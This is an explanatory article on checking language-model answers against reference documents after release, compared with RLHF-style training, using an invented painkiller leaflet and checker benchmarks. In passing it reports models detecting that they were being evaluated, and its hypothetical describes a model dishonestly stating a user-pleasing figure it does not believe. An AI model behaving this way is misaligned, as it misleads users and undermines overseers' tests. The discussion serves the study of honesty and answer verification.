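# Checking language-model answers against reference documents after release, compared with training-time alignment

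## Changing a model and checking its answers

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. Its answers to questions are often right, but the wrong ones read just as smoothly. People who want fewer wrong answers can train the model further, changing its internal numbers so that it tends to behave as they intend. This is called training-time alignment, and its best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Alternatively, they can leave the model unchanged and compare its answers with documents they trust. A system that makes this comparison from outside the model is called a checker, and the documents it checks against are its reference corpus.

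Training changes the answers a model tends to give, while a checker used after release compares the model's actual answers with reference documents.

### Training: moving the probabilities

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could follow the text so far; the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the probability of a whole text as the product of these step-by-step probabilities. So for any prompt (the text a user sends), a model has an output distribution, which is a probability for every possible answer. If a user asks a model a hundred times who was president of the United States in 2006, nearly all the replies may name George W. Bush, while a few get the dates of his term wrong. The model's weights, the billions of numbers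 that training adjusts, determine this distribution.

The first and largest stage of training teaches a model to continue documents, using text mostly from the web. Lambert shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model at this stage, continued the text "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced Bush's name, followed by text about the governor of Florida, John McCain's seat in the Senate, a treaty on plant varieties, and the calendar properties of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had gone through RLHF and other later training, produced two sentences, which stated that Bush was president in 2006 and that he served two terms, from January 20, 2001 to January 20, 2009.

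RLHF has three steps, which are still easiest to follow in the version that made it famous. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used that version to turn its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

1. **Examples.** A team of 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. This set had about 13,000 training prompts.
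2. **A reward model.** The contractors then ranked different answers to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts. From the rankings OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score that predicts how well the contractors would like it.
3. **Optimisation.** The language model wrote answers to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the weights so that high-scoring answers became more probable. No person labelled anything in this step.

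The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text, such as summaries, the rate of made-up information fell from 41% to 21%. Both models and these rates are long out of date, but they show that training can lower the rate of made-up information without giving readers a way to tell whether a particular summary contains any.

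Training also aims at much more than factual accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model that was helpful, honest and harmless, and they acknowledge that their procedure fitted it to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers. RLHF is no longer the only method used in later training. Lambert describes it alongside training on example answers and a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics where a program can confirm the result. All of these methods change the weights, and so change the answers that every later user is likely to get.

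### Checking: a verdict on one answer

A checker runs after the model has finished its answer. It takes the answer, usually with the question, searches the reference corpus for relevant passages and returns verdicts on individual claims, which are statements from the answer that a reader could judge on their own. A claim is supported if it follows from a passage in the corpus, contradicted if a passage conflicts with it, and marked "not found" if the corpus does not settle the matter. The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes a family of methods that retrieve evidence for finished responses in this way, without access to the model's internal parameters.

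The Tülu answer about 2006 includes the president's name, the claim that he served two terms, and two dates. A checker with a good encyclopedia as its reference corpus should find support for all of them. If unlucky sampling had led the model to put the end of Bush's presidency in January 2008, the checker would find that claim contradicted, and whoever runs it could correct the answer or hold it back. But the model's weights would not change, so the next person to ask would be just as likely to get 2008, and the checker would have to catch the error again.

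Under the same check, a broad encyclopedia would support much of the untrained model's rambling answer, even though nobody wants such an answer. Jeb Bush was governor of Florida in 2006, and McCain was a senator who later lost to Obama. Both models in Lambert's pair of answers named the right president. The later training visibly changed the form of the reply, which checking individual claims does not measure.

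Commercial checkers already exist. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes one that takes an answer and source documents and reports whether the answer is "grounded" in them. Its fast mode returns only grounded or ungrounded, so it does not distinguish claims the sources contradict from claims they never mention. In one example, a customer asks for the current interest rate, the model answers 5%, and the source gives 4.5% as of July 2024. The service marks the answer as ungrounded and can propose the lower figure instead. If the bank has since raised its rate to 5% and nobody has updated the document, this correction will make a right answer wrong, so Microsoft tells customers to keep their sources accurate and current.

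### What a checker is easily confused with

Several other techniques also leave the model's weights unchanged or also compare answers with documents. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, reviews 116 works on reducing false or unsupported output without retraining the model, and sorts most of them by what they act on: the input evidence, the scores of candidate tokens, the model's internal states, the claims in a finished draft, or the decision whether to answer. Only five of the 116 works fall mainly under finished claims, compared with 48 under internal states. Huang attributes this imbalance to the review's own emphasis. The classification is still useful because it prompts readers to ask when a method acts and on what.

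Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a document collection and puts the passages it finds into the prompt before the model starts to write. This changes the answer but does not check it. In *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Verification*, Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2023) note that the search may miss the relevant passage, or the model may have the right passage and still not reflect it. They therefore added a separate small model that examines the retrieved knowledge and the answer for these errors, and triggers a new search or a new draft when it finds one. RAG and checking can thus work in sequence, often using the same documents. *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, describes a check that compares a response with a reference source and with the user's query. When the same passages are used for both RAG and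 checking, the check can show that the answer departed from them, but not that the passages themselves were wrong.

Other methods change the output while the model is writing. Context-aware decoding, one of the techniques in Huang's review, runs the model with and without a supplied passage and favours the tokens that the passage makes more probable. Like a checker, it leaves the model's weights unchanged. But it needs the token scores, where a checker needs only text, and it produces an answer without a verdict on it. Huang notes that if the passage contains a wrong date, the method may push the model towards that date.

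A method closer to checking has the model write several complete answers and keeps the best one. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes an early experiment on mathematics problems, in which a trained "verifier" estimated the probability that each candidate solution was correct and the system output only the top-ranked one. With a verifier, a model with 6 billion weights slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion. However, the verifier relied on what it had learned in training and had no reference corpus, so it is not a checker in the sense used here.

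Testing a model before release can involve the same procedure as checking its answers afterwards. FActScore, a benchmark that Huang discusses, compares the individual facts in long answers with a knowledge source, as a checker does. But a test estimates how often a model errs on a chosen set of questions, while a checker judges the answer that one user got to one question. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give three reasons why good test results are not enough: the same input can produce different outputs, real use varies in ways that no controlled test covers, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated.

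Filters for forbidden content sit in the same place as many checkers, between the model and the user, and vendors sell them in the same package. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) lists denied topics, harmful content and sensitive information among the things a customer can block. Unlike a checker, a filter needs no source document, because it classifies what a text is about or what it might do. A harmless sentence with the wrong date therefore passes the filter, while the checker can pass accurate instructions for something dangerous if the corpus contains them. MuleSoft's gateway software, which sits between applications and models, sends each response to one service that checks for harm categories and to another that compares it with the sources.

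### When the check happens, and who can run it

"After release" means after the model has gone into use, and an answer can then be checked at two different moments. One is before delivery, when the model has written its answer but the user has not seen it. MuleSoft's gateway intercepts the response at this point, forwards it if it passes, and returns an error if it fails. The user has to wait for this check. Many chat products stream their answers, showing each word as the model produces it, and according to MuleSoft's documentation, its gateway passes streamed responses through without moderation. A user reading a streamed answer can see a false claim before there is a complete answer to check.

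Answers can also be audited after users have received them. Because nobody is waiting for a reply, an auditor can search a larger corpus, bring in human experts and look for patterns across thousands of answers. But an audit can't keep an error from someone who has already read it. The auditor also needs the corpus as it stood on the day of the answer, since an answer of 4.5% that was right in July 2024 would look wrong against a newer rate sheet. Rao and colleagues also report that reliable reference answers for systems in use often arrive late, cost a lot or do not exist.

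Who can run these checks depends mostly on access. Retraining a model requires its weights, whereas a checker requires the answer, usually the question, and a reference corpus, so people who could never retrain the model can still check its answers.

The developer has the widest access. It can check answers on its own service before delivering them, audit its own records, and train the model on what it finds. It sees less when other companies build products on its model, since it may learn how they use the model only if they tell it. If it has published the weights, it may see none of the answers that downloaded copies give.

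A company that deploys someone else's model, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot, is well placed to check answers before delivering them. Every answer passes through its systems, and it owns the price lists and policies that should settle the customer's question. It also does not need the developer's help. AWS's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock can now detect hallucinations & safeguard apps* (2024) announced an interface that evaluates responses from any custom or third-party model. Because the service can assess text without calling a model, the company could also use it to check stored answers later.

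Users can compare an answer with any source they like before acting on it. This check happens after the answer is delivered, so it is technically a small audit. A single user sees too few answers to estimate how often the system errs. Checking also takes work, and participants in the workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues asked how to reduce it.

To audit delivered answers, an outside auditor needs the company's logs of what users asked and what answers they got. Those logs may contain personal data that the company cannot lawfully share without consent, or that it has promised its business customers to keep private. Without logs, an auditor can still put its own questions to a public chatbot. This is useful, but it is testing rather than auditing delivered answers, because no user received them. The workshops drew about 200 outside experts, along with staff from more than ten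 federal agencies. Participants complained that third-party evaluations tend to be one-off, and Rao and colleagues still list "who is responsible for monitoring?" among the open questions.

Many organisations can check a model's answers, but comparatively few can change the model, which makes checking an attractive option. A checker with a decent encyclopedia could probably catch a wrong year in an answer about a president. It doesn't seem suited to dealing with a rambling reply, or with an accurate answer to a request that the model should have refused. Which failures can people leave to a checker, and which must they deal with in the model itself?

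## The difference between supported, true and honest answers

A checker tests only whether the claims in an answer follow from the reference corpus. Readers usually want to know whether the answer is true, meaning that its claims match the world, and they may also care whether it is honest, meaning that the model believes those claims. How much people can rely on a checker therefore depends on how often supported answers are also true and honest.

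### An invented leaflet

The medicine, leaflet and conversation in this example are invented. Pellorin is a painkiller that people can buy without a prescription. The leaflet in the box, dated 2021, reads:

> You should take Pellorin tablets with food. Do not take more than three tablets in 24 hours. You can use Pellorin for up to ten days without seeing a doctor. Do not take Pellorin if you take a blood-thinning medicine, because the combination can cause serious bleeding.

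In 2025 the manufacturer cut the ten days to five, after reports of stomach damage. The checker's reference corpus still contains the old leaflet. The manufacturer also sells Pellorin as a syrup, which the tablet leaflet does not mention.

A user with a sore back tells a chatbot that he wants to take Pellorin for the next ten days, and asks for advice. The answer makes five claims:

1. You should take the tablets with food.
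2. You can take up to four tablets a day.
3. Pellorin also comes as a syrup.
4. You can take it for ten days without seeing a doctor.
5. It is good value for money.

The answer leaves out the warning about blood thinners.

To judge honesty, we also need some idea of what the model believes. Suppose a researcher has asked the same model about Pellorin dozens of times, in neutral wording. It consistently recommended taking the tablets with food, gave limits of four tablets a day and five days of use, and called Pellorin good value. When the researcher asked whether there was a syrup, about half the replies were yes and half were no.

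| Item | Does the leaflet support it? | Is it true? | Is it honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take with food | Supported | True | Honest |
| Up to four tablets a day | Contradicted | False | Honest but mistaken |
| Also comes as a syrup | Not found | True | Unclear, as the model has no settled belief |
| Ten days without a doctor | Supported | False since 2025 | Dishonest, as the model otherwise gives five |
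| Good value for money | Not found | An opinion, with no fact to match | Honest |
| Warning left out | No verdict, as there is no claim to check | No false statement | No statement to compare with a belief |

The checker catches the overdose, which was an honest mistake. It passes the ten-day claim, which is false and which the model did not make when asked a neutral question. It marks the opinion "not found" only because neither of its other two verdicts fits better.

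### What it takes for a source to support a claim

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, give the most careful definition of support. They call a sentence "attributable to identified sources" (AIS) if it meets four conditions:

1. The system supplies, along with the sentence, a set of passages P from some corpus.
2. A reader can tell what the sentence means in its context.
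3. The sentence, rewritten so that it makes sense on its own, is a statement and not, say, a question.
4. A generic reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s", where s is the rewritten sentence, read as of a particular time.

A checker for finished answers usually has to find P itself, but it can apply the same "according to" test.

The rewriting matters because sentences in a conversation depend on what came before. In one of their examples, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system answers "he was 25 years old". Nobody can check that sentence without the question. Its rewritten form is "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A Wikipedia-style paragraph gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. The paragraph never mentions his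 age, but a reader can work it out, so the claim passes.

Rashkin and colleagues had human annotators apply the definition. They hid the source while the annotators first decided whether an answer was interpretable, because people tend to use the source to fill gaps in a vague sentence. In a sample of 200 questions, annotators found only 43.0% of the answers from one small, untuned model interpretable and judged 82.6% of those attributable, so the second figure alone would make the model look much better than it was.

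The relation behind "follows from" is called textual entailment. By the usual definition, a text entails a hypothesis if someone reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most probably true. Researchers have run contests in recognising entailment since 2005, and *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) reproduces the labelling rules from the first. Entailment runs in one direction. The leaflet's limit of three tablets entails that ten tablets in a day are too many, but "ten tablets are too many" does not entail a limit of three. The text must also entail the whole hypothesis, so the leaflet does not entail "Take Pellorin with food and plenty of water", because it does not mention water. The inference need not be certain, and readers may use common knowledge.

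Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018) show in *Defining Textual Entailment* that formal logic, though apparently stricter, gives the wrong results. A difficult theorem can follow logically from a few axioms, yet no ordinary reader would infer it from them. Conversely, readers infer from "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived" that some passengers died, because a writer who knew that everyone survived would have said so. That inference does not follow logically, since "most" is still correct if everyone survived.

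Korman and colleagues therefore still appeal to human readers, but they say a text entails a hypothesis if a typical reader would be *justified* in inferring it from what the text states. This seems the better definition for a checker to use. Many people might infer from the leaflet's ten days that ten days are safe for everyone, but the next sentence, about blood thinners, shows that they would not be justified in doing so.

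### When "not found" means "false"

The syrup exists, but the leaflet doesn't mention it. When a search returns "not found", the claim may be false, or the corpus may omit a true claim. The result should lower a reader's confidence more when the corpus would be likely to contain the claim if it were true.

Suppose a legal assistant's answers cite 1,000 court cases, 800 real and 200 fake, and the court's register lists 99% of its real cases. A search will fail to find 8 real cases and all 200 fake ones. About 96% of the cases marked "not found" are therefore fake, so it is reasonable to treat them as false. Suppose instead that the answers make 1,000 claims about minor historical facts, again 800 true and 200 false, and that an encyclopedia covers 30% of the true claims and contradicts none of the false ones. The search will fail to find 560 true claims and all 200 false ones. Almost three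 quarters of the claims marked "not found" are true, so a system that deleted them all would delete mostly correct information.

Database designers call the first policy the closed-world assumption, which treats whatever the records do not contain as false. It requires a corpus that is complete for the question at hand, and even a good register can lack sealed cases or yesterday's filings. A search can also miss a real case because of a misspelt name. Even a complete register of case names can only be used to check whether a case exists, so checking it won't catch an answer that cites a real case for a ruling the judge never made.

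A document may be complete on some matters and incomplete on others. If the Pellorin leaflet listed every ingredient and aspirin was not among them, a checker could safely treat "the tablets contain aspirin" as false. The leaflet would still not show which other products the manufacturer sells.

Some research builds the closed-world assumption into its definition of "correct". In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) count an output *y* as correct when a reference *y\** entails it (*y\** ⇒ *y*). They suggest that the reference could be the Wikipedia pages related to a question, or even "all facts accessible via Google". Under this definition, a true claim that the reference omits counts as incorrect, just like a false one. The definition is mathematically convenient because it classes every output as either correct or incorrect. But a reader needs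 to know what the reference was to interpret a figure such as "90% correct".

A hospital might still choose to show patients only claims from approved leaflets and so withhold the syrup claim. This could be sensible for medicines, as long as nobody tells the patient that the syrup doesn't exist.

### Two documents, conflicting documents and misleading truths

Some claims follow only from several passages together. Suppose the chatbot had written "You should not take Pellorin with warfarin". The leaflet rules out taking Pellorin with blood thinners, and a separate guide lists warfarin as one, so the claim needs both documents. The AIS definition allows for this, since P can be a set of passages. In another example from Rashkin and colleagues, the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, support the claim that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The reader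 has to add them up, know that these three films make up the trilogy, and assume that all the figures are for the cinema versions.

Whether the leaflet alone could support the warfarin claim depends on the standard. The contest rules let readers use common knowledge, and many adults know that warfarin thins the blood. Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to assume nothing beyond what the text conveys, which would probably make the claim unsupported until someone supplied the guide. This stricter rule will flag claims that any pharmacist would accept, but allowing common knowledge risks letting the checker's own mistaken beliefs affect the verdict.

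Support is harder to judge when sources disagree. If the corpus contains both the 2021 leaflet, which gives a limit of ten days, and the manufacturer's 2025 notice, which gives five, then "according to the leaflet, ten days" and "according to the notice, five days" are both correct. Formal logic doesn't help, because a contradiction implies every statement. Korman and colleagues point out that under a purely logical definition of entailment, a contradictory text about the capital of New York would entail that El Paso is the capital of Texas. Human readers don't reason like that, and they also withdraw an inference when they learn more. Someone who had read only the leaflet could justifiably infer a limit of ten days, but not after reading the notice as well.

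Whoever runs the checker has to decide which documents take precedence, perhaps by date or by issuing authority. The time in the AIS definition fixes the meaning of phrases such as "over 15 years ago", but it does not show whether a passage is out of date. The first entailment contest told annotators to ignore tense, because the two texts might come from different dates. That simplification was fair for a test of language understanding but would be dangerous for medical advice. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately make no judgement about whether a source is right, and leave its quality to separate measures. In the journal version, Rashkin, Collins and colleagues (2023) specify that the source should be independent, which at least rules out a passage that the model wrote to support its own answer.

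An answer can also mislead when every claim in it is true. Suppose an answer states that 70% of patients in a trial felt better after a week on Pellorin, and that doctors have recommended it for twenty years. Both claims are true, but the answer omits that 70% of the patients on a placebo in the same trial also felt better. A checker that assesses each claim separately will pass both, and the reader will think the trial showed that Pellorin works.

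The missing warning is the same kind of failure. If someone corrected the four tablets to three and the ten days to five, every factual claim in the answer would be true, but a user on warfarin could still follow it and end up in hospital.

A definition of support can be broad enough to cover such cases. Rashkin and colleagues' annotators judged whole outputs, and their instructions counted misleading wording and missing important context as "not fully attributable". An assessor who reads the full answer next to the full leaflet has a good chance of noticing an omission, but a list of the answer's separate claims would not show it. *Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal by Owain Evans and colleagues for standards on what AI systems may assert, similarly distinguishes narrow truthfulness, which means avoiding false statements, from a broader kind that also rules out misleading people with true ones.

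### What a model believes

It is debatable whether a language model believes anything. Researchers who measure honesty mostly set that debate aside and look for consistency. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) describes a test that uses propositions whose truth is known and that models might be expected to lie about. The test records what a model states, elicits its belief separately, and checks that the belief is consistent. The honesty score compares the statement with the belief, and the accuracy score compares the belief with the truth. The imaginary researcher who asked about Pellorin dozens of times was using roughly this method.

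*Representation Engineering* (2023) names two causes of false statements. One is a capability failure, where the model expresses a mistaken belief, and the other is dishonesty, where it does not express the belief it has. The four tablets are a capability failure and the ten days are dishonesty. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) adds that a model may have no belief on the matter and make something up. It hypothesizes that wrong answers to ordinary general-knowledge questions usually arise this way, and that models generally do not give wrong information when they "know" the right answer, unless special prompting or training leads them to. The paper adopted this assumption about the models of 2023 to keep its definition workable.

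The model seems to have made up the syrup claim, which happened to be true. Whether the claim was dishonest depends on the definition of honesty, and *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) collects several. Under the narrowest definition, a model is honest if it states only what it believes. Others also require it to know the limits of its knowledge and convey its uncertainty. By that standard, the model should have written that there might be a syrup, and stating it as fact was a small failure of honesty even though the claim was true.

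A checker would return the same verdict on "four tablets" whether the model was mistaken or lying. The difference hardly matters to the person about to take the tablets, but it matters a good deal to a developer, because a mistaken model may need better information, while a model that abandons the correct figure to please a user already has that information.

### Judging models by truthfulness

Evans and colleagues propose judging AI systems by whether their statements are true, rather than by whether the systems are honest. They also call a system undeluded if its beliefs match the world. Honesty alone does not protect the public from a deluded system, as the four tablets show. Honesty is also hard to establish from outside, because a court or regulator would need to find out what a model believes, whereas anyone can compare its statements with the evidence. And a rule that required only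 honesty would allow a model to make false claims that helped its company's sales, as long as the model believed them.

Even a careful system will state some falsehoods, so Evans and colleagues suggest a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods". These are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that a system could feasibly have recognised as such. The ten-day claim would count, since the model gave the right figure when asked neutrally. If a model had only ever had access to the 2021 leaflet, the same claim would still be false but perhaps not negligent.

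Under their proposal, evaluators would test a system before deployment and certify that it met the standard. After deployment, a body would adjudicate particular statements that the system had made to real users. Adjudication resembles the audits of delivered answers described in the previous section, but an adjudicator decides whether a statement was true and can look beyond a fixed corpus, so a good one would find the 2025 notice.

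*Truthfulness standards and credibility*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, questions how much harm a truthfulness standard would prevent. It argues that for most tasks, misleading users will sometimes improve a system's performance, so the system could still do harm through implicit suggestion or through falsehoods that fall just short of negligence. The trial with the dummy pills is an example of implicit suggestion.

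A more basic objection is that somebody has to decide what is true. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that political interests could capture the evaluators and use them for censorship and propaganda. They suggest allowing cautious statements on questions that evaluators cannot settle, and treating overconfident ones as negligent. A system could not flatly assert that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment, but it could report that this seems to be so in most places and that many people disagree. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that people also dispute which questions are controversial. A partisan may regard the other side's disagreement as bad faith and reject even the cautious version. The commenter also doubted that existing truth-checking institutions have a good record.

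A commenter in the Alignment Forum's discussion of the proposal suggests, as a partial answer, that users can question an AI system further, for instance by asking for the best opposing argument or how it would bet on a concrete version of the claim. The commenter concedes that some users won't ask, and that the bias may also affect the follow-up answers.

This objection is much stronger for questions about the minimum wage than for questions about how many tablets someone can take in a day. Evaluators can settle many factual questions without a political dispute, and a truthfulness standard could start with those. Source checking avoids some of these disputes because people can agree on what a leaflet contains even when they disagree about whether it is right. But someone still has to choose the leaflet. In the Pellorin case, that person left the 2021 edition in the corpus, and the checker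 approved a limit twice as high as the correct one.

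## How a checker reaches its verdicts

Most checkers work in six steps. They split the answer into claims, rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own, drop any claim that no document could settle, search the corpus for passages, judge whether those passages support the claim, and combine the results. Language models do much of this work, and an error at any step can make the verdict wrong even when the documents are right.

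### From an answer to claims

Suppose the chatbot's answer about Pellorin read:

> You should take the tablets with food, and you can have up to four a day. It also comes as a syrup. You can take it for ten days without seeing a doctor, and it's good value for money.

The first step splits these three sentences into five claims, because a single sentence often mixes right and wrong information. In the first sentence here, the leaflet supports taking the tablets with food but contradicts the figure of four a day. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found such mixtures in 40% of the sentences in short biographies written by ChatGPT.

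Splitting a sentence into separate claims can change its meaning. Careless splitting might turn the last sentence into "You can take Pellorin for ten days" and "You can take Pellorin without seeing a doctor". A lenient judge would find support for both in the leaflet, although the second has lost its time limit. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) therefore has a model identify how the parts of a sentence relate before it separates them. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) uses a procedure that splits first and then restores any missing links of time, cause or comparison.

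A splitter can also leave something out. If it omitted the four tablets, no later step would catch the overdose, because there would be no claim to check. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes measuring how much of the original text the extracted claims cover. At the time, there was no standard way to evaluate extraction, even though earlier work had found that fact-checking results depend on extraction.

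The second step rewrites "It also comes as a syrup" as "Pellorin also comes as a syrup". This is easy here, but if the answer had just mentioned ibuprofen, the rewriting model might take "it" to mean ibuprofen, and a pharmacy's documents would support the result. The model could also correct the answer by accident. If it had learned the right dose in training, it might write "three tablets" in place of "four", and the checker would approve a limit that the user never saw. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* lets the model answer "Cannot be decontextualized" where it would otherwise have to guess. A second prompt has a model inspect the extracted claims using the question, the sentence and the surrounding text, but no outside knowledge.

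The third step drops "good value for money" because it is an opinion. Niwa and colleagues' annotators classed 9% of the claims in their collection as opinions. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that a checker which treats everything as verifiable will also extract examples and hypothetical cases, and then count them against the answer. But a filter that keeps only statements of fact might discard advice such as "You should take the tablets with food". That would do little harm, but the same filter might discard "You should take four tablets a day", where an unchecked error could do more.

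### From claims to verdicts

A checker can read a single leaflet in full for every claim, but a hospital's corpus might contain thousands of documents, so the checker has to search it. Niwa and colleagues had a model turn each claim into a short keyword query, took the top 30 web results, and kept up to ten pages from a list of approved sites such as government departments and newspapers. The searches collected 10,011 different pages, of which the annotators used only 667 as evidence.

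For the claim about four tablets, a search might return the leaflet's sentences about food and the ten days but miss the one with the daily limit. The checker would then mark the claim "not found", the same verdict it gives the claim about the harmless syrup, even though four tablets is an overdose.

If the search succeeds, an entailment model compares "Do not take more than three tablets in 24 hours" with "You can take up to four Pellorin tablets a day". The model usually produces a score, and the checker's operator sets the threshold above which a claim counts as supported. The two sentences differ mainly in a number, which a model can overlook. One remedy is a separate rule that compares numbers. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, tested a commercial checker with such a rule, and it rejected 107 supported claims while catching 29 unsupported ones. Unsupported claims were much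 rarer than supported ones in their test, which may make the rule look worse than it is, but it clearly produces many false alarms.

Other claims require the checker to connect several sentences. *MiniCheck* (2024) gives the example of a broadcast interview in which one speaker says that airlines blame the weather and labour problems for what they can't control. Another replies, "Weather, I understand. Labor: Come on, airlines". A language model summarised this as experts disagreeing with the airlines about both. To catch the error, a checker has to work out that the second speaker accepts the airlines' explanation about the weather.

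The last step combines verdicts, first across passages and then across claims. *MiniCheck* describes a checker that passes a claim if any one document supports it, so the ten-day claim would still pass with both the old leaflet and the 2025 notice in the corpus. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a more conservative rule that marks a claim as contradicted if even one sentence conflicts with it. This would catch the ten-day claim, but it would also reject a true claim whenever the model misread a single sentence as conflicting.

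The simplest way to score an answer is by the share of its claims that pass. With the opinion removed, the old leaflet supports two of the four remaining claims, so the Pellorin answer scores 50%. Each claim counts equally, so the overdose lowers the score as much as the syrup does. Niwa and colleagues had people mark which claims directly answered the user's question, and only a quarter did. All six models they tested as checkers were 4 to 12 percentage points less accurate on these claims than on supplementary ones, although the difference was statistically significant for only three.

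### FActScore and MiniCheck

Min and colleagues designed FActScore to compare models, but later checkers took over much of its method. They asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. Freelancers divided each biography into "atomic facts", short statements containing one piece of information, starting from a list that a language model had drafted. Other freelancers then looked for each fact in English Wikipedia. The score of an answer *y* is

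*f(y)* = atomic facts in *y* that the source supports ÷ all atomic facts in *y*

and a model's FActScore is the average of *f(y)* over all the prompts that it did not decline to answer. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity AI, which could search the web, 71.5%.

The formula assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they come fairly close to meeting these conditions, but medical leaflets do not. The score also does not account for omissions, such as the missing warning about blood thinners.

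Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues built an automatic version that searches Wikipedia and has a language model judge each fact. They used it to score 6,500 biographies from 13 more models, which would have cost $26,000 with human checkers. Its estimates differed from the human scores by less than 2%. That is impressive for ranking models, but a user who reads one answer needs the individual verdicts to be right, and wrong verdicts can cancel out in the overall score. If a checker wrongly passes 10 facts out of 100 and wrongly rejects 10 others, its score will match the human one even though 20 verdicts are wrong.

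Some of the human verdicts were also doubtful. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 of Perplexity AI's facts that annotators had rated as not supported. Annotators had rejected seven because the person's Wikipedia page didn't mention something it should have included, such as a film role, though no particular sentence on the page conflicted with them. Another three were annotation errors, typically because the information was on a different Wikipedia page.

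Biographies of 110 to 150 words contained 26 to 41 atomic facts each, so checking every fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 separate judgements. Using a large model for each judgement would make checking an answer much more expensive than writing it. To reduce this cost, MiniCheck introduced small models trained to make the judgements instead.

The checker's developers had few real errors to train on, so they had GPT-4 create some. Given the fact that Ana is older than Ben, for example, GPT-4 would write two sentences that support it only together, such as "Ana was born in 1980" and "Ben was born in 1985", and then a document containing both. It would also write a second document without one of the sentences, which would usually no longer support the fact. A model trained on both documents has to learn to combine the two dates, because looking for familiar words won't distinguish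 the documents. Another method removed sentences from real documents. The two methods produced about 14,000 examples, and the developers added 21,000 difficult ones from an existing entailment collection.

The best of the resulting models had 770 million weights. According to *MiniCheck*, it matched GPT-4's accuracy at a four-hundredth of the cost while checking whole sentences, without a separate step to split them. It returns only "supported" or "unsupported", so it can't distinguish the overdose example from the syrup example.

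### How accurate current checkers are

MiniCheck's developers also assembled LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark made from existing collections of claims and documents, in which people had judged whether the document supports the claim. It now has eleven collections and a public leaderboard. The measure is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims kept + share of unsupported claims caught)

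Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here. In RAGTruth, the largest collection, 92% of the claims are supported, so a checker that approved every claim would have 92% accuracy but 50% balanced accuracy.

In mid-November 2026, the model nimble-v4-max had the highest average on the leaderboard, 79.45%, and the top five systems were within about one percentage point of each other. Hobbs and Hinson report 79.51% for GauntletScore, which their company sells. They acknowledge that this lead is not statistically significant, because the uncertainty in their score is about one point in either direction. They fixed the system before running the test and published its verdict on every claim, so others can recompute the score, but the system is closed. Progress seems to have been slow, since *HalluGuard* (2025) reported a score of 77.6% on the same benchmark for Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose open model.

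The averages hide large differences between collections. The leading published systems score around 90% on one called REVEAL and only about 60% on ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions that experts wrote. They also hide differences in the kinds of mistakes that checkers make. GauntletScore consults three models, which Hobbs and Hinson do not name. Readers A and B are "decision models", which return a probability for a fixed question and generate no text, and Reader C is a general-purpose frontier model. They compared all of these on 2,992 of the benchmark's claims:

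| Checker | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| Reader A alone | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Reader B alone | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Reader C alone | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

A hospital might prefer Reader C because it misses fewer unsupported claims, while a company that has to pay someone to review every flag might prefer Reader A.

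When most claims are sound, even a fairly good checker produces more false alarms than catches. On RAGTruth, GauntletScore caught 91% of the 1,269 unsupported claims, or about 1,150. It also flagged 15% of the 15,102 supported ones, which is about 2,280, so only a third of its flags were right. (Strictly, a false alarm is a flag on a true claim, and these labels record support, not truth.)

False alarms also add up within an answer. The answers Niwa and colleagues collected averaged 11 claims. If a checker accepts 82% of supported claims and its errors are independent, an answer with 11 supported claims has only an 11% chance of passing without a flag. For a checker that accepts 89%, the chance is 28%. Real errors probably cluster in difficult answers, which would raise these chances somewhat, but a company that withheld every flagged answer would still withhold many good ones.

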